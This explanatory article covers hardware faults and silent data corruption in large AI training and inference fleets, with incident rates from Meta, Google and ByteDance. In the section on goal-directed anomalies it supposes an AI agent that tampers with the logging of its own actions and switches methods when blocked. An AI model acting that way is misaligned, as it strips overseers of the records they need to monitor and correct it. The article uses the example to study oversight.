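# Hardware Faults as a Cause of Strange Behavior in AI Models, and as a Rival Explanation for It

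## What hardware faults are and where they can enter a model

A hardware fault is a physical defect or disturbance in a computer that can make it store or compute a wrong value. Large AI models run on thousands of specialized chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), and each chip performs trillions of operations per second. At that scale, even rare faults occur regularly. Most do no harm, but a few change the numbers that make up a model or the text it produces. To an observer, the result may look like strange behavior by the model.

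A faulty chip can cause a model that normally answers well to return nonsense to one question, or a training run that has gone smoothly for weeks to suddenly get worse. Other possible causes are a software bug, calculations whose results fall outside the range the number format can represent, chance (models usually pick their words partly at random), and something the model learned in training, which could include an aim its developers never intended. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of defective GPUs at the technology company ByteDance, reports that engineers start with the code and usually reach a hardware diagnosis only after exhausting the software explanations, often days or weeks later.

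### Crashes, detected errors and silent corruption

A fault does not always lead to a wrong result. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adopts four categories of outcome from the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-center hardware. A fault is benign if the program's output is still correct without any repair. It is corrected if a protective mechanism finds and repairs the error. In a detected unrecoverable error, a check finds the error but cannot repair it, and the program normally stops. In silent data corruption (SDC), the output is wrong and the hardware gives no error signal. A fault can also crash a program, for example by sending it to a nonexistent memory address.

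Crashes and detected errors delay work, but the operator knows that something went wrong. After a silent corruption, the program continues with the wrong number, though it may still crash later. In one case at ByteDance, a silent error corrupted a count during training. A later operation failed because two blocks of data no longer had matching sizes, and the error message pointed to a line of code that was correct.

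Silent data corruption (SDC) is called silent because the hardware doesn't signal the error. Its effect on the model can range from nothing to a collapse. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, note that SDC may resemble harmless numerical noise but can also cause divergence, where training stops converging, or a loss spike, a sudden rise in the model's measured prediction error. Later computation often removes the error's effect, which engineers call masking. For instance, rounding can absorb a tiny deviation, and multiplying by zero eliminates any finite error.

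### Transient, intermittent and permanent faults

A transient fault is a brief disturbance in hardware that otherwise works correctly. Cosmic rays produce showers of neutrons in the atmosphere, and when a neutron hits an atomic nucleus inside a chip, the collision can release charged particles that flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Traces of radioactive material in a chip's packaging can do the same. This one-time change is called a soft error. It doesn't damage the chip, and it disappears once the program writes a correct value to the same place.

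Permanent faults are lasting defects. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, trace them to three origins: defective chips that pass the factory's tests, weak structures that fail early in a chip's working life, and wear that builds up over years of use. Factory tests cannot catch everything. Angione, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *Special Session*, point out that tests covering 99% of possible faults would still miss about 10 million of them on a device with a billion logic gates. (These are places where a defect could go unnoticed, and a given chip has defects in few of them, if any.)

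The simplest permanent fault is a "stuck-at" fault, in which a point in the circuit always reads 0, or always reads 1, whatever the input. Whether it causes an error depends on the data, because a point stuck at 1 does no harm when the correct value there is 1.

An intermittent fault is a lasting defect that shows only at times. Many are timing problems. Each signal in a chip has to arrive before the next tick of the chip's clock, and a worn or badly made connection delays the signal slightly. The result is still correct if there is time to spare, but if the chip runs faster, hotter or at a lower voltage, the signal may arrive too late and the circuit records a wrong value. Angione and colleagues describe silent errors that appear only under particular combinations of voltage, clock frequency, temperature and workload, and Meta reports that a device may begin to fail computational checks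 only after months of use. A chip can therefore pass a short test and still corrupt a long training run.

In principle, engineers can tell the types apart by running the same calculation again on the same chip. An error from a transient fault will almost certainly not return, a permanent fault will give the same wrong answer, and an intermittent fault may or may not. Meta's engineers, however, use "transient" for faults that depend on load, such as those of an overheating device, which count as intermittent under the definitions above.

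Lasting hardware defects seem to matter more for large AI systems than the cosmic rays usually featured in popular accounts of bit flips. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), the silent corruptions that operators see in large training runs usually come from latent hardware defects. Meta likewise reports that silent corruption in its dense modern accelerators occurs at well above the rate of soft errors from cosmic rays. This matters when interpreting the experimental literature, since many experiments simulate a single passing flip, which is easier to simulate than a lasting defect but apparently less common in practice.

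### What error-correcting codes protect

The main defense against bit flips is the error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data. The simplest kind of extra bit is a parity bit, which records whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. A single flip in the group makes that record wrong, which reveals an error but not its location. An error-correcting code keeps several parity bits for overlapping groups. Each possible single flip makes a different combination of them wrong, so the hardware can identify the flipped bit and flip it back. Standard server memory uses 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data, which is enough to correct any one flip among those 72 bits and detect any two, but the code can fail when three or more bits flip.

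Data-center GPUs have this kind of protection. NVIDIA lists correction of single-bit memory errors among the features of its Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell chips. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the protection works on NVIDIA's A100 and H100 GPUs. A code that corrects single flips and detects double ones covers the main memory and the caches, the small, fast memories close to the arithmetic units. The links between GPUs use a checksum and resend the data if the checksum does not match. When the code cannot repair a memory error, the system tries to terminate the programs using the affected address. A serious memory error therefore typically stops the job and leaves an entry in a log.

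Some memory faults cause more errors than the memory's error correction can fix. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver circuit in HBM3, the stacked memory used on recent GPUs. A driver typically serves 32 data bits per access, but the correction built into the memory chip handles only 16, so one broken driver can cause more errors than the chip can correct.

The larger gap in protection is in arithmetic. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) traces one error through an H100. The chip's tensor cores, its units for matrix multiplication, multiply many pairs of numbers and add up the products. A particle that strikes these circuits can flip a bit of the sum. No check covers that bit, because the sum has just been calculated and there is no earlier correct copy to compare it with. The wrong sum then moves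 through the caches into memory, where ECC protects it as if it were correct.

Field evidence fits this account. Zheng and colleagues compared defective GPUs with healthy ones and found no relation between ECC error counts and silent corruptions. Temperatures, clock frequencies and the chips' status registers also looked normal. Engineers could catch silent corruptions by doing every calculation twice and comparing the answers, but according to Tung and colleagues this takes twice the computation, or three times if the system must also determine which answer is right. Few operators would accept that for a whole training run.

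### What one flipped bit does to a number

How much a flip matters depends on which bit it hits. A common number format in AI is bfloat16, which represents a number with 16 bits: 1 for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 7 for the fraction. It works like scientific notation in base 2. If *s* is the sign bit, *e* the whole number that the exponent bits spell out, and *m* the fraction bits, then an ordinary value is

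x = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × 1.m

where "1.m" is a binary number between 1 and 2. The value 1.0 has exponent bits 01111111, which is 127, and a fraction of zero. The value 0.5 has exponent bits 01111110, which is 126.

| Original value | Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | lowest fraction bit | 1.0078125 |
| 1.0 | highest fraction bit | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | sign bit | −1.0 |
| 1.0 | lowest exponent bit | 0.5 |
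| 1.0 | highest exponent bit | infinity |
| 0.5 | highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| 4.0 | highest exponent bit | about 1.2 × 10^−38 |

Infinity appears because the format reserves the exponent 11111111 for special values. This exponent represents infinity if the fraction is zero, and "not a number" (NaN) otherwise. NaN is the result of an undefined operation such as zero divided by zero. The same flip turns 0.5 into a very large but finite number, because the resulting exponent is one below the reserved value.

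According to Ko and colleagues, a flip in the fraction changes a value by at most half its size, while a flip in exponent bit *p*, numbered from 0 (lowest) to 7 (highest), multiplies the value by 2^(2^p) if the bit goes from 0 to 1 and divides it by that factor if the bit goes from 1 to 0. For the highest exponent bit, the factor is 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38. Every number smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in that position, so a flip there makes it enormously larger. Many of the numbers in a neural network are small. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the same point about gradients, the quantities used to adjust a model during training. The smaller a gradient is, the more of its exponent bits are 0 and the more often a flip enlarges it.

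Bfloat16's wide exponent makes it convenient for training but also vulnerable to bit flips. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) compares number formats in language models as they generate answers and finds that bfloat16 recovers worst from bit flips. Whole-number formats and float16, an older 16-bit format with 5 exponent bits, recover better.

Real faults are more complicated than a single bit flip, though. Tung and colleagues simulated stuck-at faults in the logic gates of a data-center GPU and examined about 600 million corrupted output values. Roughly half had become zero, mostly because a fault in the control circuits kept an operation from running. Infinities and NaNs made up about 1%. Among the ordinary bit flips, fewer than 40% involved a single bit, and the exponent bits were the least likely to change. The simulation covered one chip design and short test programs, so the exact shares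 may differ on other hardware. The results do suggest that the flips in the table that greatly enlarge a value are closer to the worst case than to the typical one, and that a software check for infinities and NaNs would miss most corruptions.

### Where a fault can enter during training

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer of the model, the chips combine the incoming numbers with that layer's weights and pass the results, called activations, to the next layer.

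Training repeats one cycle many times. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text and predicts each next token. The loss measures how far off the predictions were. In the backward pass, the chips work back through the layers to compute the gradient, which measures, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The optimizer step then moves each weight slightly in a direction meant to lower the loss. Common optimizers also keep running averages of past gradients. At intervals, the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and training state from which the run can restart.

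In large training runs, each group of chips usually holds an identical copy of the model and processes different text. The groups then average their gradients so that every copy gets the same update.

A fault can enter at each of these points. A wrong activation corrupts the predictions for that batch and possibly the gradient. A fault in the backward pass corrupts the gradient directly. If this happens before the averaging, the error reaches every copy of the model, because the other chips use the value without checking it. Averaging only divides the error by the number of copies, so with 10,000 copies an error of 10^38 is still 10^34. Many training programs cap the size of updates, partly to limit errors like this. If a fault occurs on one chip during the optimizer step, after the averaging, that chip's weights may no longer match the rest. Meta's engineers also describe a case in which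 corrupted gradients stay within a plausible range and training appears to progress while the model does not improve.

### Where a fault can enter while a model answers

Running a trained model is called inference. The model processes the user's prompt, then generates its answer one token at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the software uses the scores to pick one, and that token is added to the input for the next step. Inference involves no gradient or optimizer, and the weights are supposed to stay the same.

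When a model generates text, a fault can corrupt a weight in memory, an activation, or the scores used to choose the next token. The error shows in the text only if it changes which token is chosen, and the model then continues from the altered text. The software also keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) deals with bit flips in a shared block of this cache, where the system stores one copy of the values for a prompt that many requests have in common. A single error there can affect the answers of several users.

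### Passing values and stored weights

The most useful distinction for judging strange behavior is between an error in a temporary value and an error in the stored weights. Tyagi and colleagues apply it to training, where the computation uses a wrong activation once and discards it, whereas an error in a weight's gradient enters the model's parameters and stays there. But Xia and colleagues point out that a corrupted activation can also affect the gradients of the same training step, and so change the weights. A corrupted activation cannot reach the weights this way during inference.

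How long a problem lasts depends largely on where the error occurs. An error in a temporary value on a healthy chip affects one training step or one answer. An error in a cached prompt persists while the system keeps using that cache. If a weight changes in the memory of one machine serving a finished model, every answer from that machine uses the wrong weight until someone reloads the model. A weight corrupted during training is saved in the checkpoint and copied with the model, unless later training happens to undo the damage or engineers go back to an earlier checkpoint.

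A defective GPU can hold a correct copy of the weights and still repeatedly compute wrong intermediate values, perhaps only for certain inputs. To a user, this may look like a lasting flaw in the model. The flaw would disappear if the same model ran on another machine, whereas a flaw caused by a corrupted checkpoint would remain.

### Goal-directed anomalies

Most of the strange behavior described so far amounts to a model getting worse, but AI safety researchers are concerned with a different kind, called a goal-directed anomaly. This is unexpected behavior that steers toward a consistent outcome across situations and adapts to circumstances. For example, an AI agent might interfere with the logging of its own actions during several unrelated tasks and, when one method is blocked, try another. An agent that deletes a log file once, among otherwise garbled commands, would not meet the definition.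 Neither would a model that produces the same garbled word in every answer, because repetition alone is not adaptation. The definition covers only what the model does and leaves open whether it has intentions in any deeper sense.

Two separate questions remain about hardware faults. The first is how often they change a model's weights or outputs, which is a matter of measurement. The second is whether people could confuse those changes with a goal-directed anomaly, which depends on what the changes look like. Faults could be common but produce only gibberish, crashes and small losses of quality that nobody would take for a plan, or they could be very rare and still matter if even one produced something coherent. Engineers might read a purpose into the output of a broken chip, or they might blame a broken chip for behavior the model had learned.

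## How often faults occur: records from production fleets

Several companies have published records of silent data corruption in their fleets, meaning all the machines they operate. The companies count different things, such as defective chips, interrupted training runs, or errors that a monitoring system confirmed while training continued. Converted to a common scale, the training records suggest that a run on 10,000 GPUs has a detectable silent corruption about once every one to two weeks. No company appears to have published a comparable figure for inference.

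### Reports on ordinary processors

Two papers drew attention to the problem in 2021: "Silent data corruptions at scale" from Facebook (now Meta) and "Cores that don't count" from Google. Both concerned central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run most software. They dealt with defective chips that had passed factory tests, whereas earlier research had mostly studied soft errors from cosmic rays.

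Google's engineers used the term "mercurial cores" for processor cores (the independent processors on a CPU chip) that compute wrong results only some of the time. According to the blog post *Silent Data Corruption Meets Stochastic Software* (tianpan.co, 2026), such a core might fail only when a particular instruction runs on particular input values at a particular temperature. Google traced corrupted encryption keys, broken database indexes and the deletion of live data to these cores.

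Meta tested hundreds of thousands of machines over six years and found hundreds of devices that silently corrupted data, according to *Veritas* (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the University of Athens and Meta. *Veritas* also reports that Meta, Google and Alibaba have disclosed a rate of about one defective CPU per thousand.

The Alibaba figure comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*. The study covered more than one million processors, according to an extended version, and Wang and colleagues found 361 defective processors per million. Electronic Design's *How Multi-Stage Detection Prevents Silent Data Corruption in AI Processors* gives the same figure. This rate is about one in 2,800, so "one per thousand" only roughly summarizes what the three companies found.

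Most of Alibaba's defective processors never reached customers' workloads. According to the breakdown reproduced in a blog post titled *Slient Data Corruption*, tests before the processors entered service found about 326 of the 361 defective processors per million, and regular tests afterward found about 35, or roughly one processor in 29,000. (The post prints the rates as percentages, but they match 361 per million only as parts per ten thousand.) The failure rate did not fall with newer chip designs.

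These numbers are high by the chip industry's standards. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) write in *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that at least ten times as many defective chips get past factory tests as the industry's targets allow. They say this is true of every type of computing chip in data centers, including AI chips.

### One fault per thousand devices

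Meta reported a similar figure for current hardware in a July 2025 post. It wrote that silent data corruptions "now occur at about one fault per thousand devices", compared with an earlier rate of one per million for bit flips from soft errors. Meta links the change to the denser circuits in AI accelerators.

The two numbers probably measure different things, though they look like a thousandfold increase. The one-per-million figure resembles an assumption in older research. According to *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022), studies that simulated faults modeled soft errors at one fault in a million devices. The newer figure seems to cover chips with a lasting defect.

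Meta also doesn't specify whether "devices" means CPUs, AI accelerators or both, and it gives no time period, so nobody can convert the figure into corruptions per hour. The figure most likely means that about one device in a thousand has a defect that can corrupt data. Dimitris Gizopoulos, who worked on the study by Chatzopoulos and colleagues, reads the CPU figure this way in a post for the blog Computer Architecture Today. He explains that operators have identified a defect in one chip out of a thousand, and that the number of corruptions per day or hour remains unknown.

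If the figure applies to GPUs, a cluster of 16,384 would contain about 16 defective ones, though some might never affect a given training run.

### Llama 3 and the 2.78-hour figure

One of the few public counts for a single AI training run comes from Llama 3, a language model that Meta trained on 16,384 H100 GPUs. The run stopped 466 times during a 54-day period. *Addressing Hardware Failures and Silent Data Corruption in the AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Krishnamoorthy and Zorian, 2025) reports that 419 of these interruptions were unexpected, and that hardware problems caused 78% of those. According to tianpan.co, Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption, which is 1.4% of the 419.

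According to a frequently repeated statistic, hardware failed every 2.78 hours during this run. Zheng and colleagues give this figure, as does *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It is 54 days divided by 466 interruptions, which include 47 planned ones and some unplanned ones that had nothing to do with hardware. Unplanned interruptions alone came about every 3.1 hours, which fits the "every 3 hours" in *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026). If 78% of the unplanned interruptions had a hardware cause, hardware stopped the run about every four hours. Silent data corruption stopped it once every nine days.

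The six cases cover only corruption that interrupted the run and that Meta's engineers recognized, so they would exclude a wrong value that slightly changed the weights while training continued.

### Google's Gemini

Google trains its Gemini models on its own AI chips, called TPUs. Zheng and colleagues write that Google observes a silent corruption every one to two weeks in its TPU clusters. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* gives the same interval as an expectation for large training runs, but mistakenly lists it under Meta. The difference matters somewhat because an expectation could come from a calculation rather than a count. Neither source gives the number of chips, so the interval can't be converted to a rate per chip-hour.

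For Gemini 2.5, a later model, Google added a way to check suspected corruptions. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google uses numerical analysis to pick out suspicious results and then reruns the computation. Rerunning it makes a count of corruptions more reliable, because a strange value alone doesn't prove that the hardware made an error.

### ByteDance's AEGIS deployment

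The most detailed public record comes from ByteDance. Its engineers built AEGIS, a monitoring system that checks calculations during training and confirms suspected errors by repeating the calculations and comparing the results. They ran it on the company's training jobs, some with around 10,000 GPUs, for a total of 35 million GPU-hours. Lei and colleagues report 18 confirmed incidents on 13 GPUs.

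Only three of the 18 incidents showed up as training failures, such as a loss that was not a number. In the other 15, training continued with wrong values, so an operator who relied on crashes and error messages would have missed them.

All the incidents came from GPUs with lasting defects. The engineers could reproduce the errors on the same GPUs, though this sometimes took days. Lei and colleagues call these faults permanent, but under the definitions used here they are intermittent, because the same calculation on the same GPU did not always go wrong.

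AEGIS confirmed no one-off error on a healthy GPU. If such errors occur at random, finding none in 35 million GPU-hours suggests, with 95% confidence, a rate below one per 12 million GPU-hours. The real upper limit is higher, because AEGIS checked only a sample of some kinds of calculation to save computing time. Still, the result supports the view that lasting defects cause most silent corruption in large training runs. AEGIS also found no corruption in the links between GPUs, which have their own error checks.

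Thirteen of the incidents occurred in the first half of the deployment and five in the second. Lei and colleagues attribute the drop to removing faulty GPUs. If both halves had the same number of GPU-hours, the rate fell from one incident per 1.3 million GPU-hours to one per 3.5 million. The explanation is plausible, but with so few incidents, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten even if the rate were constant.

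The count is also incomplete. ByteDance searched for missed errors by repeating whole training tasks and examining unexpected crashes, and found one more faulty GPU, whose error had occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS did not check. Another GPU raised six warnings within a month, but existing diagnostic tools could not reproduce a fault. Every GPU also had to pass stress tests before joining a training job, so the AEGIS figures exclude the most obviously defective chips.

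In related work at ByteDance, Zheng and colleagues report that a separate diagnostic system found 40 defective GPUs. They give neither the size of the fleet nor the number of GPU-hours, so the count can't be converted to a rate. The 40 may also include some or all of the 13 GPUs that AEGIS found.

### ByteDance's "implicit errors"

Another ByteDance figure, 6,096 "implicit errors" in three months, is much larger. Zheng and colleagues cite it next to the Llama 3 and Google figures when discussing how often hardware faults occur. A reader could easily take it for a count of silent corruptions.

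The number comes from Wan and colleagues, who use "implicit" for failures that give no clear sign of their cause. Their records cover 778,135 training jobs and divide the implicit failures by symptom:

| Symptom | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Job stops making progress without ending | 5,506 |
| Training becomes slower | 442 |
| A value becomes "not a number" (NaN) | 148 |

More than 90% of the cases are jobs that hung. A hang can come from a network fault, a wrong setting or many other problems, so it is usually weak evidence of whether a chip computed a wrong number. The 148 NaN cases are a more typical sign of corruption, but bad data and software bugs can also produce NaNs. Wan and colleagues also looked at the causes of incidents over one month in jobs with more than 2,000 GPUs, and found only four NaN cases. Three came from the infrastructure, a category that includes both hardware and the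 software beneath the training program, and one came from the user's code.

The number of silent corruptions could still be higher than 148. A silent error can crash a program, as the corrupted count did in the earlier ByteDance example, and Wan and colleagues would then list the crash as an explicit failure. Their table therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on silent corruptions. It also doesn't include GPU-hours, so it can't be compared directly with the AEGIS figures.

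### The training records on one scale

GPU-hours allow comparison between training runs of different sizes. Llama 3 used 16,384 GPUs for 54 days, or about 21 million GPU-hours. Dividing the GPU-hours by the number of events gives the average number of GPU-hours between events, and dividing that by 10,000 gives the average number of hours between events on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs.

| Record | Events | GPU-hours per event | Time between events on 10,000 GPUs |
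|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, all confirmed incidents | 18 | 1.9 million | 8 days |
| AEGIS, faulty GPUs | 13 | 2.7 million | 11 days |
| AEGIS, incidents visible as training failures | 3 | 12 million | 49 days |
| Llama 3, interruptions from silent corruption | 6 | 3.5 million | 15 days |
| Llama 3, all unplanned interruptions | 419 | 51,000 | 5 hours |

AEGIS found one faulty GPU per roughly 300 GPU-years. A company with one GPU could expect to run it for centuries before finding it faulty, if the GPU lasted that long and the rate stayed the same. The interval shrinks in proportion to the number of GPUs. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, such as one built by the AI company xAI, the AEGIS rate would mean a confirmed incident about every 19 hours.

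Google's interval fits these figures. At the AEGIS rate, a cluster of about 5,800 to 11,600 chips would have one incident every one to two weeks. This is only a rough check, because TPUs and GPUs are different chips and Google may define an event differently.

The Llama 3 rate is lower than the overall AEGIS rate, as expected, because it includes only interruptions. It is about three times the AEGIS rate per GPU-hour if we count only the three AEGIS incidents that were visible as training failures, which is a closer comparison. The difference could reflect the age of the GPUs or how strictly each company tested them beforehand. With six Llama 3 events and three AEGIS incidents, it could also be chance.

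All these rates are imprecise because they are based on small counts. If faulty GPUs turn up independently, a count of 13 is compatible with a true rate between about one per 180 and one per 580 GPU-years. The rates are precise enough to show that silent corruption happens regularly in large training runs, but not to rank companies or chip models.

### Devices, incidents and wrong results

AEGIS found 13 faulty GPUs but 18 incidents, because some GPUs caused more than one. ByteDance has not published the number of wrong results and probably could not measure it. These three counts can differ enormously. Suppose a fleet of one million chips contains 1,000 defective ones. If each makes one error a year, the fleet produces 1,000 wrong results a year. If each makes one error a second, it produces more than 30 billion.

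How often a defective chip makes an error depends on how often programs use the broken circuit and whether the defect is active when they do. Computer Architecture Today lists further factors for a whole data center, including the number and age of the chips, how heavily the operator uses them, and which protections are in place. Lei and colleagues report a defective GPU that visibly disturbed only one of 50 runs of the same small training program. Another made errors at regularly spaced positions in a 768-by-2,048 table of results, so a single operation produced many wrong numbers.

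An incident in these records is roughly one episode that engineers detected and dealt with, whether it involved one wrong number or thousands. An incident doesn't necessarily change the finished model. Later computation may mask the error, and when AEGIS confirms an incident, engineers can return to an earlier checkpoint and discard the affected steps. The figure of one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours is therefore not an estimate of how often hardware permanently alters a model.

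The device counts are loosely comparable. If the same 10,000 GPUs had done all the computing in the AEGIS deployment, it would have taken almost five months, and the 13 faulty GPUs would be 1.3 per thousand, close to Meta's figure. However, ByteDance doesn't report how many different GPUs took part, and if there were more than 10,000, the rate would be lower.

### Memory errors on research clusters

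Memory errors are easier to count than arithmetic errors because error-correcting codes detect most of them. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 11 months of records from two research clusters at Meta, one with about 16,000 NVIDIA A100 GPUs and the other with about 8,000. Together the clusters ran 4 million jobs and used more than 150 million GPU-hours, over four times as many as the AEGIS deployment.

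When a job failed, Kokolis and colleagues looked for hardware problems recorded in the job's last ten minutes or the five minutes after it ended. By this measure, GPU memory errors caused 1.4 job failures per million GPU-hours on the larger cluster and 3.7 on the smaller one. At those rates, 10,000 GPUs would have one such failure every three days or every 27 hours, respectively. They list thermal noise, cosmic rays, and defective or worn memory as likely causes, so the count includes both transient and lasting faults. They also note that studies from a decade earlier found ECC errors to be common.

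AEGIS confirmed about 0.5 silent incidents per million GPU-hours. Memory errors that stopped a job on Meta's clusters were three to seven times as frequent, although the companies, workloads and counting methods differ. Bit flips in memory must be even more frequent, because a repaired flip doesn't stop a job.

Other kinds of hardware failure outnumber both. Kokolis and colleagues estimate from their data that a hardware failure would stop a job on 16,384 GPUs every 1.8 hours on average, which is more often than Llama 3's unplanned interruptions on a cluster of the same size. For a job on 131,072 GPUs, they project a failure about every 14 minutes. Nearly all of these failures are obvious to the operator, and a stopped job cannot produce strange behavior.

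Memory errors that escape detection matter more here, and their rate is unknown. AEGIS caught at least one case. A GPU stored a number during the forward pass, and one bit had changed when the GPU read it back during the backward pass. Error correction did not respond, and Lei and colleagues suspect that it had failed.

### Why the counts are lower bounds

All these figures count only corruption that somebody noticed. Corruption is easier to notice in storage systems, which can save a checksum, a short number calculated from the data, and check the data against it when reading it back. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* cites a 41-month study by the storage company NetApp that documented more than 400,000 checksum mismatches across 1.53 million disk drives. GPU arithmetic normally has no such record, so operators have to repeat calculations, add their own checks or wait for visible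 symptoms.

The number of defective chips that operators find in a fleet depends on how they look for them. According to Meta (2022), manufacturers typically test a server or CPU for a few hours, and the company that assembles the system then tests it for a couple of days at best. Tests this short can easily miss intermittent faults. Once machines are in service, Meta runs one set of tests on each of them every 45 to 60 days and a set of shorter tests alongside normal work. It also looks for suspicious patterns in software crashes, a method it reports outperforms the tests by 41%.

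The differences are at least as large for GPUs. ByteDance compared AEGIS with the chip vendor's diagnostic tests on eight machines that had already shown silent corruption. AEGIS identified all eight, and the vendor's tests identified two. These machines were harder to catch than most because they had passed stress tests before entering service. Another ByteDance study reported that such tests found about 70% of faulty machines, so a company that used only those tests would still undercount its defective GPUs.

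A better health check can also make a fleet look less reliable. Kokolis and colleagues found that failure rates tended to rise when they added a new check, because it revealed a problem that had probably existed all along. On their larger cluster, the overall failure rate varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days within a year, so one month's rate may be a poor guide to the next.

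Counts can also be too high. One AEGIS alarm came from a bug in ByteDance's training software, which had written data to the wrong place in memory. The engineers recognized the bug, but a company with less thorough checks might have blamed the hardware. The 18 AEGIS incidents are less likely to include such mistakes, because the engineers reproduced the errors on the same GPUs. The count of six Llama 3 interruptions relies on Meta's own attribution.

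Companies also have commercial reasons to keep failure rates private. In Computer Architecture Today, Gizopoulos calls these rates valuable trade secrets and expects chip makers to disclose less about silent corruption than they did about soft errors, because the cause now lies in their own products. The public figures come from a handful of companies that chose to investigate the problem and publish results, so it is hard to tell whether their fleets are typical.

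### Inference fleets

No operator appears to have published a measured rate of silent corruption for models that are answering users. Meta warns that a persistent fault in an inference system can affect thousands of users, but doesn't say how often such faults occur. NVIDIA, in the summary of a talk for the engineering conference @Scale, calls the effect of silent corruption on large-scale training and inference "poorly understood". The Open Compute Project published a white paper on silent data corruption in AI in August 2025. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Ensuring AI Reliability*, people from NVIDIA, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies wrote it.

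The gap may exist partly because errors are harder to notice during inference. During training, engineers watch the loss curve closely and can compare many copies of the model that should agree with one another. A user's question usually gets one answer from one copy, so the user has no correct version to compare an odd answer with. Asking again may produce different words even on healthy hardware.

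Meta's device figure allows a rough estimate of the share of answers that defective GPUs could affect. If one GPU in a thousand is defective and each copy of a model runs on eight GPUs, about 0.8% of copies would include a defective GPU. If all copies are equally busy, those copies would produce about 0.8% of the answers. The share of corrupted answers would be smaller, perhaps far smaller, because the defect would have to act while the model was producing the answer, and the error would have to survive later computation and change the text. Public fleet records do not show how likely either step is.

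The AEGIS rate doesn't transfer directly to inference either. Inference runs different calculations, often in different number formats, so the same defect might cause more or fewer errors than in training. The biggest difference would probably be how long a faulty GPU stays in service. ByteDance removed its faulty GPUs once AEGIS had found them, but an inference fleet without such monitoring could keep using one for months.

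## Tests on machines known to be faulty

Fleet records include counts of silent corruptions but show little about how a defective chip affects a calculation or a model trained on it. Researchers have studied these effects on hardware known to be faulty. Engineers at ByteDance repeated the same calculations many times on GPUs that had produced wrong results in the company's clusters. A team from Harvard and Amazon Web Services trained models on faulty servers and compared them with models trained on healthy ones. Most of the models from faulty servers had different weights but performed about as well as those from healthy servers, while two scored zero on the task they had been training for.

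### When defects appear

Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Thirteen had disrupted live training jobs, and the other ten had failed offline tests in which engineers ran real training workloads and checked the numerical results.

New hardware usually goes through a burn-in test, a period of heavy load that exposes weak parts before the machine enters service. Only 25% of ByteDance's confirmed defects showed up during burn-in. Another 25% appeared in the first two months of service, 10% within six months, and 40% around a year after deployment. At Alibaba, by contrast, tests before service found about nine in ten of the defective CPUs.

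Zheng and colleagues conclude that the GPUs deteriorated with use. Once a GPU began to corrupt data, its errors usually became more frequent. The vendor's analysis suggests that sustained heavy computing gradually changes the electrical resistance of the arithmetic circuits. The dates when engineers first noticed errors are weaker evidence of wear on their own, because a factory defect that rarely causes errors could also go unnoticed for a year.

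### Which calculations go wrong

GPU software consists largely of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation. Zheng and colleagues recorded the kernel in which each of the 23 GPUs first failed. Four first failed in plain matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a language model, and another four in a kernel for mixture-of-experts layers, where each token passes through only part of the layer. Three first failed in FlashAttention, a fast method of computing attention, the operation by which a model relates tokens to one another. The remaining 12 first failed in six other kinds of kernel, two in each, including one that calculates an average.

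The engineers repeated matrix multiplication in different number formats on four GPUs that had faults in that operation. GPUs can multiply matrices on their tensor cores or, more slowly, on general-purpose arithmetic units. TF32 is a reduced-precision format for tensor cores, and INT8 stores whole numbers in 8 bits.

| Defective GPU | 32-bit, general-purpose units | 64-bit, general-purpose units | Bfloat16 and float16, tensor cores | TF32 and INT8, tensor cores |
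|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | correct | correct | correct |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | correct | wrong |
| 3 | correct | wrong | correct | correct |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | correct | wrong |

All four GPUs gave correct results in bfloat16 and float16, the formats used for most of the multiplication in training. Zheng and colleagues suggest that circuits for high-precision arithmetic fail more often because they are larger and more complex. That is plausible, but four chips are too few to establish it. One of the AEGIS cases described below also involved a GPU with the opposite problem. Some training steps use 32-bit arithmetic, so a chip that computes correctly in bfloat16 can still corrupt a model.

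Whether a defective GPU makes an error can also depend on the size of the numbers it is multiplying. The engineers ran matrix multiplications on three defective GPUs and varied the size of the inputs. In 32-bit arithmetic, two of the GPUs made errors across the whole range, while the third made them only when the inputs fell within certain bands. In 64-bit arithmetic, one GPU got every result wrong and took 50 times as long as normal, and another was wrong less than 1% of the time. One GPU's errors were smaller than 0.001, which later computation could easily absorb, while another's were on the order of 10,000.

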